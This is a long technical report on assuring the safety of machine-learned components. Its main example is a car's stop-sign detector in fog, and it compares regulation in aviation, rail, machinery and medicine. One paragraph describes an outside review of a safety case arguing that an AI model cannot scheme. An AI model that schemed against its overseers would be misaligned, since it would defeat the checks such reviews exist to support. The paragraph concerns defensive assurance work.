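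In an example from Werling and colleagues, a team working around the clock reviews every *minimal risk manoeuvre*, in which a car brings itself to a safe stop. If unexpected incidents cluster in one area, the team shuts the system down there, using criteria it set in advance. Designers have to make such a shutdown safe for cars that are already moving, which must either hand control to an attentive driver or complete a safe stop.

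A car without a connection won't receive a shutdown order. Under one of Abbaspour and colleagues' requirements, a car that hasn't updated its map for 24 hours may not drive fully automatically unless a sufficiently complete offline map confirms that it is inside its ODD. Designers could similarly limit how long a car may drive fully automatically without checking for shutdown orders, but with no exception for offline maps.

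After correcting a model, developers must decide how much of the approval process to repeat. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 requires renewed approval of any modified AI system before it returns to operation, including a retrained model whose architecture is unchanged.

Vehicle law determines whether a government authority must also approve the change. The European Commission regulation provides for a number that identifies the software relevant to a vehicle's approval. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance systems, also covers software identification and the extension of an approval after a modification. A new model that allows the car to drive in thicker fog would probably need such an extension, because it changes the conditions under which the authority judged the car safe.

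A UN forum adopted an international regulation for driverless cars on 24 June 2026 that requires a safety case and continuous monitoring in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group still lists "system updates and thresholds" as a later topic, so the question of how large a change should require a new approval may remain open for some time.

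In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating how manufacturers manage AI development, so that they would not need renewed approval for each model update. The proposal partly resembles the change plans that some medical regulators approve in advance. It would let manufacturers correct faults quickly, but a good process doesn't prove that a particular update is safe. A reasonable compromise would let manufacturers release a retrained model after fresh tests if its requirements and ODD stay the same, but require a new decision by the authority before relaxing either.

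Cars also stay on the road long after production ends. Another UN proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would clarify that manufacturers can get approval extensions for software updates to vehicles already registered.

The update must keep the model and its safeguards consistent. If retraining raises the haze limit, the car must receive the new model and the new visibility threshold together. Otherwise, a car with the old model and the new threshold could drive in fog in which it can't reliably detect stop signs. The reverse mismatch would only make the car more cautious than necessary.

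## Recording design decisions for safety assessors

If a team excludes thick fog from the operational design domain (ODD), an assessor may ask two years later why the car slows down when visibility falls to 312 metres. The engineer who chose that threshold may have left, and nobody can work out the reason from the code. The team therefore has to record its decisions as it makes them, in enough detail for an outsider to check them.

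### What an assessor has to reconstruct

| Record | What an assessor should be able to work out | Example for the sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture description | What each component receives and must guarantee, and what the components share | The visibility monitor uses the same camera as the detector |
| Development process description | Who does what, in which order, and what has to be true before the next step begins | Developers may not open the verification data |
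| Development log | What the team tried, what it chose and why | The team rejected a candidate that found more signs because it also made more false detections |
| Traceability links | Which hazard led to each requirement, and which test checked it | The haze test checks the requirement on fog |

An assessor can compare the process description, which sets out what the team planned, with the log of what it did. If the plan calls for training each candidate network five times and the log contains one run, someone should be able to explain the difference.

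The AMLAS method, which Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, calls for separate logs for data collection, training and verification. The verification log includes the steps that kept the test data away from the developers. A sample training entry records that the team set a classification threshold to keep false positives in the development data below a limit. Recording this reason is far more useful than recording the threshold alone, because a later developer can see what might go wrong if someone changes it. In Hawkins's stop-sign example, the developers log the type of model, the training methods, the justification for each and the improvement they observed.

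### From hazard to test result

The table follows one hazard through Hawkins's example.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car drives through a stop sign in fog |
| Requirement on the detector | Locate stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames |
| Requirement on the model | Keep a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 over four levels of fog |
| Requirement on the data | Include every viable combination of conditions |
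| Measure | Add synthetic fog to images |
| Test | Increase artificial haze until the score falls below 0.90 |
| Result | The model meets the target up to a haze level of 0.5 |

An assessor can read down the table to find requirements that nobody tested, and up it to find tests and measures that serve no known purpose. The team can also use the links to find what a change affects, such as the images and tests it has to review if it shortens the detection range from 80 to 60 metres, or the test results it has to renew if it retrains the model.

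A complete chain can still contain a bad step. Here, a model can reach an mAP of 0.90 and still fall short of the 95% detection rate. AMLAS therefore requires a separate claim that the model requirements are a valid translation of the system requirements. The usual evidence is a review by domain experts or a simulation of a system that exactly meets the model requirements.

### A decision record for fog

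The record below covers the choice between a visibility monitor and an ODD restriction. The speeds and distances come from the earlier fog calculation, and the test results and reference numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | D-47: exclude thick fog from the ODD and use a monitor to enforce the limits |
| Context | Model 3b meets its mAP requirement only up to a haze level of 0.5 |
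| Options | (a) Keep all fog in the ODD and let a monitor slow the car as visibility falls. (b) Exclude fog and rely on regional weather reports. (c) Exclude thick fog and let a monitor enforce the limits |
| Reason | With (a), the car would have to drive at 10 km/h when visibility is 30 metres, and other traffic could hit it from behind. With (b), it could enter a local fog bank without noticing. Option (c) avoids both problems |
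| Limits | Up to 50 km/h if the monitor reads at least 312 metres; up to 30 km/h from 144 metres; no automated driving below that |
| Assumptions | At haze level 0.5, half the contrast remains. The monitor overestimates visibility by at most 20%. The decision software needs no more than 20 frames |
| Expected effect | The detector meets its requirement in all the fog that remains in the ODD. Automated driving is unavailable for about 1% of driving time |
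| Evidence | T-112: haze test of model 3b. T-130: 900 monitor readings on 30 foggy days, largest overestimate 16%. T-131: 60 track runs, all with a safe reduction in speed or a safe stop |
| Remaining risk | Fog may thicken faster than the car can slow down. T-130 included only four nights |
| Owner | Head of perception safety. The vehicle safety manager accepted the remaining risk |
| Reopen if | A check finds a reading more than 20% too high; the team changes the camera, model, decision software or top speed; or a car misses a stop sign in fog |

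A real record would also include names, dates and software versions. The team should record the expected effect before running the tests, so that nobody can adjust the prediction to fit the results.

This record is detailed enough for an assessor to challenge. Readings from the same day probably share the same errors, so the 900 readings may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials. Thirty days without a large overestimate show only, with 95% confidence, that such errors occur on fewer than one foggy day in ten. The team would have to collect more evidence or record a larger remaining risk.

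Most of the events that reopen the decision come from its assumptions. A vaguer trigger, such as "if performance declines", would leave everyone free to decide that it hadn't declined enough. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for automated lorries that must not drive in heavy snow. The operator measures how often the lorries fail to recognise heavy snowfall, which is an example of a *safety performance indicator*. Like the logging of missed signs, this measurement requires data from another source, such as weather stations. If the rate exceeds its limit, engineers look for the cause and may then restrict the ODD, change the sensors or correct the limit.

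### An argument in Goal Structuring Notation

A decision record justifies one choice, but an assessor also has to judge whether all the measures together are enough. *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN) presents that argument as a diagram with a few kinds of element:

- A *goal* is a claim, in a rectangle.
- A *strategy*, in a parallelogram, explains how several smaller claims support a larger one.
- A *solution*, in a circle, refers to evidence.
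- *Context*, *assumptions* and *justifications* have rounded shapes beside the claims or strategies they apply to.
- A diamond under a goal means that the team has not yet supported it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that a solution is a reference to data or results, not a claim. For example, "Test report T-130" is a solution that may or may not support the goal "the monitor is accurate."

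In text form, a small argument about the measures against fog could look like this:

- **Goal 1:** The measures against fog are sufficient for the car to respond safely to stop signs.
  - *Context:* the ODD, the top speed of 50 km/h and the permitted rate of missed signs.
  - *Strategy:* argue over each step from measuring the fog to stopping the car, and over any new risks.
  - **Goal 2:** The monitor doesn't overestimate visibility by more than 20%. *Solution:* T-130.
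  - **Goal 3:** When visibility falls below a limit, the car slows down or stops safely in time. *Solution:* T-131. *Assumption:* fog on the road thickens no faster than in the track test.
  - **Goal 4:** Within the limits, the detector finds enough signs. *Undeveloped:* T-112 used artificial haze, and the team has no results for real fog.
  - **Goal 5:** False alarms from the monitor don't add an unacceptable risk. *Undeveloped.*

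To check whether Goals 2 to 5 are enough, a reviewer can assume they are all true and ask whether Goal 1 could still be false. Without Goal 3, for example, the monitor could measure the fog perfectly while the car drove on at full speed. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues found this omission in a reusable template, which had claims that the vehicle measures the conditions and recognises when it has left its ODD, but no claim that it then stops safely. They added the missing claim and concluded that anyone who finds such a gap should also correct the template.

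AMLAS provides templates of this kind for six stages of work, with placeholders for the component's name, environment and requirements. The top claim is that the component satisfies its safety requirements in a defined environment. This claim rests on the stated assumption that the safety analysis of the whole system identified the right requirements, and the makers of the vehicle have to support that assumption elsewhere. The argument then divides into one part about development and another about deployment.

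Hawkins builds the stop-sign argument in five fragments, adding one after each step: allocating the safety requirements, refining them for the model, preparing the data, developing the model and verifying it. This makes missing evidence easier to notice while there is still time to collect it. A real team would need a sixth fragment for the converted model running on the car's processor.

Some arrows in an AMLAS diagram carry a small black square, called an *assurance claim point*. It marks a place where readers might reasonably ask why they should trust the evidence. The team answers in a separate argument, for example about how it managed the data, so that the main argument stays short enough to follow.

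### Evidence that a measure works

The AMLAS template for training contains claims that the type of model, its parameters and the development process are all appropriate. The development log is the evidence for each claim. An assessor can tell from the log that the team thought carefully and applied a measure, but not whether the measure had the intended effect, so the template also calls for test results.

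| Measure | Evidence that the team applied it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rain in the training images | List of added images and inspection results | Fewer missed signs in real rain than without the synthetic images |
| Second annotator | Names and training records | Fewer wrong labels in a sample that experts checked |
| Visibility monitor | Code review and installed version | Readings close to those of accurate instruments, and a safe response by the car |
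| Verification data kept secret | Access records | A new set from other roads gives a similar result |

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the difference between a process argument, about how an organisation works, and a product argument, about how the vehicle behaves. It says both are necessary, and warns that a collection of documents from each activity is not an argument.

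Suppose the log records that developers added synthetic rain to the training data. To find out whether it helped, they train one version of the model with it and one without, then test both on 400 signs in real heavy rain. The original version, trained without synthetic rain, misses 36 signs, and the new version misses 20. The new version detects 26 signs that the original missed, but misses 10 that the original detected. If the synthetic rain made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 10 would happen by chance about once in 90 tests.

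If repeated training runs give similar results, the developers have shown that the measure helps. However, the new version still misses 5% of signs in heavy rain. Whether that is good enough depends on the requirement, so the record should give the required miss rate next to the measured one.

### Recording doubts about the argument

A basic GSN diagram contains only reasons to believe the top claim. *Assurance 2.0*, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, also includes reasons to doubt it, called *defeaters*. A defeater can concern a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. The team can resolve it with new evidence or a change to the design, or accept it openly as a remaining risk.

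The method also restricts the kinds of step an argument may contain. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) lists five: making an abstract claim more specific, replacing a claim with an equivalent one, dividing it into parts, calculating a result, and supporting a claim with evidence. A *side claim* explains why a step is valid. In the fog argument, the step from Goal 1 to the four smaller goals needs a side claim that those goals cover everything that has to go right.

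The table gives three doubts about that argument, again with invented results.

| Doubt | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's test included only four nights | Test it on 30 foggy nights | Open; no automated driving in fog at night until then |
| A dirty lens could affect both the monitor and the detector | Dirt lowers contrast, so the monitor should read too low and slow the car; a test with dirty lenses confirmed this | Resolved |
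| Fog beyond the next bend may be thicker | Slower driving reduces the risk but doesn't remove it | Accepted by the vehicle safety manager |

Teams often record such doubts inconsistently or not at all. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for a good record. The criteria include who raised the doubt and their expertise, which version of the system it concerns, why it matters, the conditions in which it applies, the limits of the response, and when to revisit it. The researchers also recommend keeping rejected doubts so that a later reviewer can see why the team dismissed them. They have applied the cards to two example systems but haven't yet studied whether other people find them useful.

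Engineers disagree about how much confidence a resolved doubt should add. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, describe two views. One is that resolving a doubt only returns the argument to where it was before. The other is that an argument that has survived many challenges deserves more confidence than one nobody has challenged. The second view seems right if the challenges were serious, but it can also encourage teams to invent easy ones. A tally of "18 out of 20 resolved" is little reassurance if the two open doubts concern the most dangerous failures. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) therefore ties confidence to the severity of the doubts as well as their number.

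Quantifying confidence in the whole argument is even harder. If an argument depends on seven independent claims, each must be 99.3% certain to give 95% confidence that all seven are true. If each is 97% certain, that confidence falls to 81%, and few people could reliably tell 97% certainty from 99.3%. Of the 19 people Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 had a negative opinion of numerical methods and only two had used one on a real system.

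### What an independent assessor checks

An assessor rarely has time to check everything, so it is sensible to pick some hazards at random and trace each one through the records to the raw test results. If one in ten of these chains is broken, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one broken chain. Working back from a few test results may also turn up failed tests that the safety argument omits.

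The argument itself needs a slower reading. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers checked an argument that an AI model was unable to scheme. Two reviewers each took a separate branch of the argument, examined every element for reasons it might be wrong, and then criticised each other's work. They found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, missing justifications for steps and unresolved doubts. The same procedure would work for a safety argument about a car. It is more thorough than many ordinary reviews. Every participant in Diemert and colleagues' study had used some form of review, but only five described checking step by step whether the supporting claims justified the conclusion.

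For the sign detector, an assessor might ask:

- Does the main claim identify the vehicle, the software version and the ODD?
- Did the tests use the model that is in the car?
- Who set the pass limit, and was that before or after the first results?
- Which tests failed, and what did the team do about them?
- What result would have led the team to choose another option?
- Does the person who accepted the remaining risk also have to meet the release date?

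When company insiders write a safety argument, they often leave out what their colleagues already know. Loba and colleagues (2025), one of whom works for the testing company TÜV SÜD, recommend including a separate part that explains the system, its operating conditions and the company's own terms and abbreviations to outsiders.

Some signs suggest that a team wrote a record after the event. All the entries may date from the week before the assessment, or an early entry may refer to a document that didn't exist yet. The log may contain no abandoned ideas or failed runs, which is implausible for a project that trained dozens of models. The expected effect may match the measured one to the last decimal place, or the pass limit may lie just below the model's score. These signs don't prove that the decision was wrong. A team that forgot to record a decision should add it with the entry's true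 date and mark which parts it reconstructed from memory. The assessor can then compare the entry with emails and the code history.

### How car companies use ISO/PAS 8800

Interviews in the car industry suggest that records are often written late. For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed 12 industry professionals and researchers about safety standards and software development. They then asked six other people to evaluate charts showing where AI tools could help a team follow ISO/PAS 8800.

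Some participants had read or heard of ISO/PAS 8800, but the researchers found almost no formal procedures for following it in their companies. They suggest that companies hesitate because no law requires it and its contents will probably change. Participants described problems with compliance at every stage of development. One said teams commonly write the program first and analyse its hazards later, which the participant called "reprehensible". Another had worked in places where teams left documentation and requirements until the end, then saw the standard as an obstacle. A third said everybody claims to comply with ISO 26262, but nobody does some of the work. Evidence for safety cases was also scattered, and people had to collect it by hand.

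These findings are based on what a small group reported, and the researchers didn't observe development work or inspect compliance documents. Eight of the first 12 participants and three of the last six worked in Sweden, and half of the first group had at least 25 years' experience, so the results may not represent younger engineers or other countries. Few participants had used ISO/PAS 8800, so many answers concerned ISO 26262 instead. The charts covered five clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 but not Clause 10, so the study offers little direct evidence about how teams record their choice of architecture. Safety engineers may also have been reluctant to admit faults in their own work, although the researchers promised them anonymity. The study shows that experienced people recognise these problems, but it can't establish how common they are.

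### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Critics object that a team writing an argument for safety will look for evidence that supports it. Loba and colleagues (2026) warn that this happens especially when the team gathers evidence first and builds the argument around that evidence. They cite the official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The review found that people preparing the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway and had missed the danger that led to the fire.

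Another complaint is that assurance cases become paperwork. Twelve of the 19 people in Diemert and colleagues' study said that they or their organisations prepared assurance cases to comply with a standard, regulation or contract. Only six had used an assessment of the case to help decide whether to deploy a system. Chen and colleagues add that engineers sometimes use GSN to document decisions they have already made. Assurance cases can also take considerable time. A large case may have about 500 elements, so spending 15 minutes on each would take 125 hours. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld cite a report that updating a safety case after a single bug fix can take more than two weeks.

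Supporters reply that these are faults in how people use assurance cases. Loba and colleagues recommend developing the argument together with the system from the start, when missing evidence can still lead to a design change. Searching for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, directly addresses confirmation bias, and 12 of Diemert and colleagues' participants had tried it. One said that their organisation had written a safety case for every release of its product, and that its first search for defeaters then found about 25 new problems, about 12 of which were difficult to fix.

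That example supports both sides. The earlier safety cases had missed all 25 problems, as the critics would expect, but a deliberate search for doubts found them. However, this is one person's account, and a fresh review without any formal argument might have found many of the same problems. The search for doubts also has no natural stopping point. Participants disagreed about whether to leave resolved doubts in the final argument, where unfamiliar readers might mistake them for unsolved problems.

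Several participants in the Chalmers study wanted AI tools to take over the collection of evidence, which may reduce some of the work involved. One of them warned that an AI tool can write a hazard analysis that reads well but is technically wrong. Good writing is therefore poor evidence that anyone has thought about the hazards, and assessors will need to spend more time examining raw results and questioning the engineers.

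For the sign detector, a reasonable compromise is to write full decision records only for choices that could change the risk to people, such as the fog limits, and keep brief automatic logs of everything else. The team could also ask a reviewer with no stake in the release date to spend a few days trying to refute the argument. If the reviewer finds nothing, the team should record what the reviewer tried, because an unsuccessful search is weak evidence to an assessor who can't see how thorough it was.

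## The same task in aviation, rail, machinery and medicine

No law requires carmakers to follow ISO/PAS 8800, and carmakers that follow it can largely decide what evidence to present. Designers of aircraft, trains, factory machines and medical devices face the same choices about architecture and training, but often under closer supervision. The rules in these fields differ most on how critical a learned model's task may be and on who approves later versions of the model.

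### Learning assurance in aviation

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft aviation standard, points out that aircraft makers normally have to trace code back to requirements but can't do this for a trained model.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for *learning assurance*, which is planned, documented work to show that the team has found and corrected errors in the data and training, and that the model will perform well enough on new inputs. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and tests on the way up. *CoDANN II* (2021), by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops AI for aircraft, describes a W-shaped version with a second V for learning.

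For a network that finds the runway in camera images, the steps could go like this:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers work out what the landing system needs from the network and list the conditions it must handle, such as visibility, approach angle and blur from vibration.
2. **Data management.** They collect, label and prepare images, then divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. **Learning process management.** Before training, they record the type of model, the training method, the starting weights and the results they will accept.
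4. **Training.** They train candidate models and compare them on the validation set.
5. **Learning process verification.** They measure the chosen model's performance on the test set. This completes the first V.
6. **Implementation.** They convert the model to run on the aircraft's processor.
7. **Verification of the converted model.** They test it again on that processor and integrate it with the other software.
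8. **Independent data and learning verification.** Someone independent checks that the team handled the data and training properly.
9. **Requirements verification.** Engineers check the network, and then the whole landing system, against the requirements from the first step.

EASA sets objectives for each part of this process in the second issue of its concept paper on AI (March 2024). The company first writes a plan for meeting these objectives. It must also report requirements that emerge during development. For example, if developers discover during training that the network needs a minimum image brightness, they have to tell the people responsible for the safety assessment.

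EASA uses "operational design domain" (ODD) only for the operating conditions of the AI part, and "operational domain" for those of the whole system. The ODD can be narrower. For example, a landing system might have to work in visibility down to 800 metres but rely on its camera only above 1,500 metres, using another sensor between the two.

The company can check whether the data are complete by counting the images in every combination of conditions. Experts then judge which gaps matter. EASA also wants the company to set requirements for its statistical checks before applying them. Otherwise, the company could try several checks and report only one that the data pass.

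### From test results to failure rates

A safety assessment needs the probability that the network will fail in flight, but developers can measure only its errors on images they have. EASA calls the difference between the error rate in development and the rate in operation the *generalisation gap* and asks companies to put a limit on it. One limit from statistical theory is

G < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ N],

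where G is the gap, N is the number of training images and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The remaining term, d, measures how flexible the type of model is. It is the largest number of examples that such a model could label in every possible way.

Even for a simple model with d = 100, a developer would need about 12 million images to be 95% sure that the gap is below one percentage point, and a neural network usually has a far larger d. EASA accepts that this kind of limit is often useless for neural networks and allows companies to derive one from testing instead. By a standard formula, about 15,000 independent test images would be enough for the same one-point margin, regardless of the network's size. Successive frames of one landing are not independent, so the test would need a great many landings.

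The result is only an average, so EASA tells developers to look for parts of the operational design domain (ODD) where errors cluster and then change the architecture or restrict the system's use. Developers also calculate how later processing affects the failure rate. If the margins are too large to meet the requirement, they go back and constrain the training or redesign the system.

### Architecture and pending rules in aviation

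Aircraft engineers assign each component an assurance level from A to E, based on the worst effect its failure could have. Level A covers failures that could destroy the aircraft, and level C covers major failures, such as those that significantly increase the crew's workload. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA accepts machine learning in aircraft only at level C or below. Designers also may not use redundancy within the AI part to lower the level of an item there. Two learned runway detectors therefore cannot split a level B requirement between them, although decomposition under ISO 26262 might suggest they could.

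The expected architecture includes a monitor that detects inputs outside the ODD and a safe response to them, such as an alert and a procedure for the crew. If designers duplicate a function, they should check that the errors of the two versions are uncorrelated.

EASA also classifies systems by their authority. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems can act under human oversight, and level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. According to EASA's comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the evidence a company must supply depends on both the system's authority and its effect on safety.

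The concept paper is guidance, but EASA already applies it to individual projects through special conditions. A full set of rules is still on the way:

- EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Comments closed in March, and the agency had yet to respond to them in September, as Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.
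- A third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released as a proposal in June, adds level 3 systems, symbolic AI and *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error. The consultation ended on 12 August.
- ED-324, the European name for the draft standard that the US body SAE International calls ARP6983, is meant to give manufacturers detailed objectives. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples should follow in mid-2027.

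ED-324 groups one or more models with the data processing they need into a *machine learning constituent*, which engineers assure as a single unit. SAE International and EUROCAE limit the first edition to supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, and they exclude human factors and information security. The objectives become stricter as the possible harm increases, up to a maximum of level C.

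The draft and EASA's guidance set that same ceiling for aircraft but differ on air traffic control. Ground software has its own scales, in which level 1 is the most demanding. The August 2025 draft allows machine learning up to level 2 on one scale and level 3 on the other, but EASA's 2024 paper excludes both levels. A company that followed the draft could therefore develop a system for which EASA would not yet accept an application.

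The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has instead tended to work out requirements from the applications that companies submit. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research that ended in 2024, describes uncertainty about how to use and certify such systems with confidence.

### Rail: mainly for tools and less critical functions

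EN 50716, the 2023 European standard for railway software, requires developers to break system requirements down into software components and check each step. Engineers choose techniques from tables according to the safety integrity level (SIL), with a "basic integrity" category below SIL 1. Someone independent of the project then assesses the software.

A draft amendment from April 2026 explains how this applies to AI. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces much of the text. The committee added only guidance, not technical requirements, because it considers standards for AI in safety-critical systems too immature to justify looser rules. It points developers to uses of AI that are not safety-critical. For software with basic integrity, the main table neither recommends AI nor advises against it.

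The draft lists four problems with learned functions: gaps in the training data, tests whose coverage nobody can measure, doubt about whether the model has learned the intended function, and the model's vulnerability to attacks and misleading patterns. The committee is not confident that current techniques or those under development can solve them. It also says that a learned function with a SIL would still need conventionally developed software around it and additional measures for the training. It does not define those measures, so a developer who wanted to use a network to read trackside signals and apply the brakes would have no agreed way to justify the design. A safer architecture would leave braking to the conventional train protection system and use the camera only to advise the driver.

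AI faces fewer restrictions as a development tool. The amendment clarifies that the table of architectural techniques doesn't directly apply to tools or to the production of source code. Developers could use a language model to draft tests from requirements, but would still have to follow the standard's rules for tools. They should record the versions of the tool, its model and its data, and consider keeping local copies, because an online tool could change or disappear, making its output impossible to reproduce.

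The consultation on the amendment ended on 26 June 2026. iTeh Standards gives 25 April 2027 as the planned publication date. Until the amendment is published, the 2023 text applies.

### Machinery and general industry

Under IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety (second edition, 2010), designers identify hazards, assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to each safety function, and choose hardware and software measures to match. For example, a forklift might brake automatically when a person is in its path. If 95% of the failures of a complex electronic component in that brake are harmless or detected, the standard's hardware rules allow the component to reach SIL 2 alone and SIL 3 with a redundant channel.

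That percentage leaves out people whom the network fails to recognise. The software part of the standard advises against using AI at either level. The standard also requires documents from every phase and an independent assessment, which another person may do at SIL 1 but a separate organisation must do at SIL 4.

ISO and IEC are preparing a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, to supply the missing requirements for AI. On its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute DIN lists three cases that Part 1 covers: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects people from an AI system, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. Designers would apply it alongside existing standards. The comment period for Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. The series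 was still a committee draft in October.

#### The EU Machinery Regulation

From January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires outside review of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and of machines that contain such systems. Manufacturers may assess many other products themselves if they follow recognised standards, but for these systems they must involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Legislators' reasons included the systems' opacity and dependence on data.

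The regulation also sets some design requirements. A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The system must make it possible to record data about safety decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. A log must list the versions of the safety software installed in the last five years.

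The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A forklift's detector with fixed weights stops evolving once it leaves the factory, so its manufacturer might argue that the rule doesn't apply. A broader reading would apply the rule to any detector that learned from data. A cautious manufacturer would raise the question with a notified body before settling on the design, because an outside assessment may require evidence that is hard to collect later.

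A change to the EU's AI Act has created more uncertainty. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) of the European Trade Union Confederation report that legislators agreed in May 2026 to remove machinery from the Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent rules into the Machinery Regulation. Until then, manufacturers can follow standards developed for the AI Act, but the legal duties behind those standards, such as those on data governance, no longer apply to them.

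Ståhl and Romani illustrate the danger with a forklift whose AI brake fails to react to a colleague and leaves no record of why. The example is a little unfair, since the Machinery Regulation's recording rule would apply if the brake counted as self-evolving. But a record of what the system decided may not show a gap in the training data. Supporters of the change wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules, but Ståhl and Romani reply that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication.

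### Medicine: approving changes in advance

In the US, a medical device manufacturer usually has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But a 2022 law lets the manufacturer include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

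A plan has three parts. Suppose a program looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list.

1. **Description of modifications.** The company intends to retrain the model on more scans and to support another manufacturer's scanner.
2. **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. For example, a new version must find at least 94% of bleeds and raise false alarms on no more than 8% of healthy scans.
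3. **Impact assessment.** It analyses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and how the tests control the risks.

If a retrained version finds 96% of bleeds but raises false alarms on 9% of healthy scans, the company can't release it under this plan. The company also couldn't use the plan to add tumour detection, because that would change the device's intended use. It keeps the test results and the reasons for each update in its quality records, which FDA inspectors can examine.

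Comparing every version with the one that the FDA originally reviewed prevents small losses from adding up over many updates. If a plan instead allowed each version to find one percentage point fewer bleeds than the last, ten updates could reduce the detection rate by ten points. The company also needs new test scans from time to time, because repeated tests on the same scans become less informative, as they do with the same stop signs.

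The guidance does not prescribe an architecture. In this example, the main structural safeguard is that the program only reorders the list of scans. A radiologist still reads every scan, so if the program misses a bleed, the scan is read later rather than not at all. A program that removed apparently healthy scans from the list would need much stronger evidence, even if it used the same model.

### Where the industries disagree

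| | Aviation (EU) | Rail (EU) | Machinery (EU) | Medicine (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Designer's main task** | Meet objectives for data, training and implementation | Use AI mainly in tools and less critical functions | Control hazards and meet the legal safety requirements | Show safety and effectiveness; optionally plan changes |
| **Structural measures** | Input monitor and safe response | Conventional software for safety functions | Limits on task and movement; human correction | Depend on the device's risks |
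| **Main records** | Learning assurance plan and results | Requirements, tests and tool versions | Technical file, safety decisions and software versions | Change plan and test results |
| **Reviewer** | EASA | Independent assessor | Notified body for self-evolving safety functions | FDA |
| **Status in December 2026** | Rules and ED-324 in draft | Standard published; AI amendment in draft | Regulation applies from January 2027; further AI rules due by August 2028 | Final guidance in use |

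#### Prescribed objectives or a separate argument for each project

Aviation authorities set common objectives so that they can compare applications and companies know what to prepare. ISO/PAS 8800 relies more on an assurance argument for each project, because AI applications vary so much.

The requirement for a generalisation limit shows a weakness of fixed objectives, since a company could spend months on a calculation and learn almost nothing about its network. But a carmaker that writes its own argument may leave out a question it would rather not answer. The two approaches differ less in practice, because EASA lets companies propose how they will meet each objective. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) also advises against treating the main themes of its framework as separate checklists. Common objectives probably work best as a minimum, with an argument to explain why meeting them makes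 the particular aircraft or car safe.

#### Frozen models or planned updates

EASA does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Halldale reports that companies can still retrain a model and release it through a controlled change. The FDA's plans also require tests before a new version reaches patients. The two agencies therefore differ mainly in how much they can approve before the new version exists.

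Updating a model calls for caution because, as Ullrich and colleagues argue, retraining makes earlier evidence obsolete. An error in an update could also affect every aircraft in a fleet at once. But in medicine, delaying updates has drawbacks too. Hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients, so a model that never changes can become less accurate, and a long approval process leaves patients with the older version.

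Advance approval makes most sense when a fresh test can show within weeks whether the new version is better, for example when a company can test it on a thousand new brain scans. An aircraft maker can't quickly show that an update hasn't increased a risk that appears once in ten million flights.

#### Whether the most critical functions may be learned

EASA says it set its ceiling at level C because experience is limited and accepted methods for the hardest objectives are lacking, and it intends to reconsider the ceiling later. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further in Halldale and calls systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach decisions. Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the FDA's guidance sets a comparable ceiling.

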